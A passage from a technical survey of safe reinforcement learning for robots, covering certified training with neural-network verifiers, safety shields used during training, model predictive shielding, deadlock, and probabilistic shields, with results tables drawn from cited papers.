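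In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) pursue the same goal without computing bounds during training. For each training example, their program searches for a nearby input that changes the units' behaviour the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. Verification became up to 450 percent faster, and the networks remained accurate. But the tests used image classifiers and small changes to single images, which cover smaller regions than the boxes on a robot's map.

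In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train a controller using the verifier's bounds. The goal is a controller with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. Earlier methods searched for states that break this condition and trained on those, which removed the counterexamples but left the bounds loose, so the final proof was slow.

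The new method covers the state space with boxes and repeats two steps:

1. For each box, compute the verifier's upper limit on how badly the condition could fail, and adjust the controller and the Lyapunov function to lower it.
2. Cut each box that still fails in two, along the input where the cut helps most.

As with Yang and colleagues' neural certificates, the training must also reward a large certified region to keep it from shrinking. α,β-CROWN then carries out the final proof, starting from the boxes that training produced.

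On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the proof time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and the certified region became 16 times larger. In a harder version, where the controller must estimate its state from sensor outputs, the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region grew by a factor of 164. These factors measure volume, so the growth in each direction is much smaller. If a region with six state variables grows equally in all of them, 16 times the volume means about 1.6 times the length in each direction. Still, the new controller has a larger certified region and a shorter proof, and no amount of extra splitting could have given the old controller both.

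*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) also puts verifier bounds into the training objective, but aims for safety over a fixed number of steps. The bounds loosen as the number of steps grows, so the method trains first for one safe step, then two, and so on, and keeps returning to states that came close to a violation. Where one controller can't cover every starting state, the method trains several for different starting regions. On driving and drone tasks, the proofs covered up to ten times as many steps as those of earlier methods, and the reward stayed high.

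### Training with the shield in place

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield doesn't have to hold back learning, though many engineers expect it to. The theorem assumes a perfect shield, which protects the largest possible safe set and changes an action only if it would take the system outside that set. During training, every action passes through this shield, as if it were part of the environment.

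The shield leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still choose the best safe policy. No shielded policy can do better, because the shield makes every policy safe. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the shielded environment has therefore found the best safe policy, as long as the robot keeps the same shield afterwards. Any loss that remains after enough training must come from the shield's excess caution. If the shield protects only half of the true safe set, training can only find the best behaviour within that half.

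Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that drives to a goal among pillars or circles inside a walled square. A perfect shield wasn't available, so they used one that allowed an action only if a simulated fallback manoeuvre could still bring the car to a safe stop. In five training runs per task, the car never violated a constraint. Its final return matched that of unshielded training on the first task and clearly exceeded it on the second.

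In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured what happens when a shield is added to a policy only after training. Their simulated drone follows a figure of eight, and the highest possible return is 250. When they trained with the shield, they also subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction and started every episode from a state the shield could handle.

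| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No shield, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Shield, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding the shield after training lowered the score by 21.9 points, and training with the shield recovered 13.9 of them. The other 8 may not be recoverable, because the permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure of eight the drone was meant to follow. A drone that follows the path exactly breaks the rules, so staying safe means losing some points. Training with the shield scored 214.1, against 210.3 for the best penalty for violations, but this difference is small compared with a spread of about 14 points.

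With a small correction penalty, the policy came to depend on the shield and flew very badly without it, as the last column shows. Shielded training also reduced chattering, in which the policy repeatedly pushes against a limit and the shield repeatedly corrects it. The motor commands' rate of change fell by more than half. On a real drone, the return rose from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375, though a policy trained only with penalties for violations reached 311.7.

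FEARL's policies met their shield only after training, so some of the SmolVLA policy's lost success might be recoverable this way.

### Recovery actions that serve the task

A fallback designed only for safety often hinders the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced a shield that, like Goodall and Belardinelli's later one, checks at each step whether a backup policy could still bring the robot to safety within N steps. If not, the backup takes over. For a robot among obstacles, the backup typically brakes, even when there is room to drive around them.

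*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) defines "recovery regret" to measure the return lost when the backup takes over. In each state where this happens, the loss is the difference between the best return still possible and the return after one backup action followed by perfect behaviour. Recovery regret is the average of these losses, weighted by how often the robot visits each state.

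DMPS keeps the safety check but tries planning before braking. When the check fails, a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that passes only through states from which the backup could still keep the robot safe. Among such sequences, it picks the one with the highest reward, including the policy's estimate of the reward after the last planned step. The robot carries out the first action and checks again. If the planner finds nothing, the backup brakes as usual. The policy also learns from the planner's actions, so it needs fewer interventions over time.

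The table shows five of the eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. The gates are gaps in rotating walls around the goal.

| Task | Overrides per episode, old shield | Overrides, DMPS | Return, old shield | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Two gates, free acceleration | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
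| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The results in the paper's table average 21 overrides per episode for DMPS and 90 for the old shield over all eight tasks, but the paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1. The number of overrides is again a poor guide to reward. The old shield made about 144 overrides per episode on each of two tasks, but its return was −1.3 on one and 6.3 on the other.

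Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of planned steps and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value kept per step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, their five-step plans reduce the bound by only about 5% (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), so the theorem explains almost none of the measured improvement. Halving the bound would take 69 steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with n. Most of the benefit probably comes from the policy's estimate of long-term reward and from what the policy learns from the planner.

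Planning took 0.4 seconds per override in unoptimised Python code. That is too slow for a robot that must act ten times per second, although faster code would help. The method also assumes that the robot can predict its surroundings exactly.

### Deadlock

A robot that never moves satisfies most safety properties. If a fallback stops the toy robot at d = 0.4 and g = 1, neither input changes, so the policy outputs the same step and the fallback stops the robot again. This repeats until the obstacle moves.

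On the task with two thick gates and free acceleration, the old shield's backup pushed the agent out whenever it tried to pass the first gate. By the end of training, most runs never got past that gate. In many runs, the number of overrides rose during training, because the policy explored less and headed straight for the goal, and the shield blocked it. Three learning methods that used penalties or limits on violations instead of a shield were also over-cautious. They learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal, and their returns were negative on all eight tasks.

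Safety proofs can't detect deadlock, so engineers have to state progress as a separate requirement. They can forbid the system from repeating recent actions, but this can leave the shield with no permitted action, as in Kim and colleagues' navigation robot. A Lyapunov function gives a stronger guarantee. Shi and colleagues verify a version whose value must fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so the system can't come to rest anywhere except at its target. The guarantee holds only if the target is fixed and nothing overrides the verified controller.

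### Accepting a stated risk

The shields described so far mostly forbid any action that could lead to a violation under the allowed disturbances. If every action carries a small risk, as on a slippery floor, such a shield may block almost all of them. A probabilistic shield instead allows a stated level of risk, such as a 5 percent chance of failure per episode.

Limiting the risk of each action, the obvious design for a shield, fails because small risks add up over an episode. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found that a shield of this kind with a stated limit of 1 percent let a power-management agent fail in 47.9 percent of runs.

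Researchers have proved that no probabilistic shield can be both safe and free of unnecessary interference in every environment. Suppose a robot enters the left or the right corridor with equal probability, and each corridor offers a safe action and one that always causes a crash. If the permitted crash probability is 50 percent, a policy that crashes in only one of the corridors is acceptable. The shield can't observe what the policy would have done in the other corridor, so to leave both acceptable policies alone, it would have to allow the crash in either corridor. It would then also allow a policy that always crashes. A safe shield therefore has to block one of the acceptable policies.

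Heck and colleagues therefore build safe shields that would become unsafe if they allowed anything more. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through recorded behaviour. They add a recorded action, together with the history that led to it, only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The table shows the share of an agent's actions that the resulting shields allow.

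| Task and agent | Failure risk without shield | No risk accepted | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Drone delivery, random | 96.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Larger drone task, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 25.6% | 74.3% |
| Power management, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 84.8% | 90.8% |

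Accepting a 1 percent risk barely changes the share of actions the shield allows for the greedy drones, which ignore safety, but raises it far more for the timid drone. At a 5 percent limit, the shield still blocks 14.5 percent of the timid drone's actions, although that drone would meet the limit without a shield. The share of allowed actions does not measure reward, which could rise by more or less than that share.

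These shields need the exact probability of every outcome. If engineers have to estimate these probabilities from data, the shield must also allow for estimation errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence, and describes an earlier method based on probability intervals as sound but overly conservative. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrives. The agent then has to try actions that the current shield forbids to find out whether they are safe, so it takes more risk at first to make the shield less cautious later.

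*ProSh* (2025) adjusts a policy's action probabilities. Its guarantee has a tolerance of γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error in the learned estimate of future violations. The tolerance vanishes as learning improves, but with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 adds about 0.1 to the permitted total.

A system can stay within its risk budget on average and still have a rare catastrophic failure, so Oh and colleagues object to risk budgets in general. Banerjee and colleagues make the same argument about self-driving cars. The arithmetic supports this objection for machines in constant use. At a permitted risk of 1 percent per episode, 100 robots that each make ten deliveries a day could have ten failures every day.

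When a guarantee states no risk, there is often a hidden one, because the shield's designers must choose how large a disturbance it has to withstand. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured model errors of up to 0.127 on a real drone, but designed the shield for errors of up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations, because planning for the outliers would have made it too cautious. The guarantee doesn't cover the larger errors, and nobody calculated how often they would lead to a violation. For a robot that could injure someone, it is still better to forbid every violation under generous disturbance limits than to accept a stated risk of injury. A stated risk makes more sense where a failure means a lost parcel or an empty battery.
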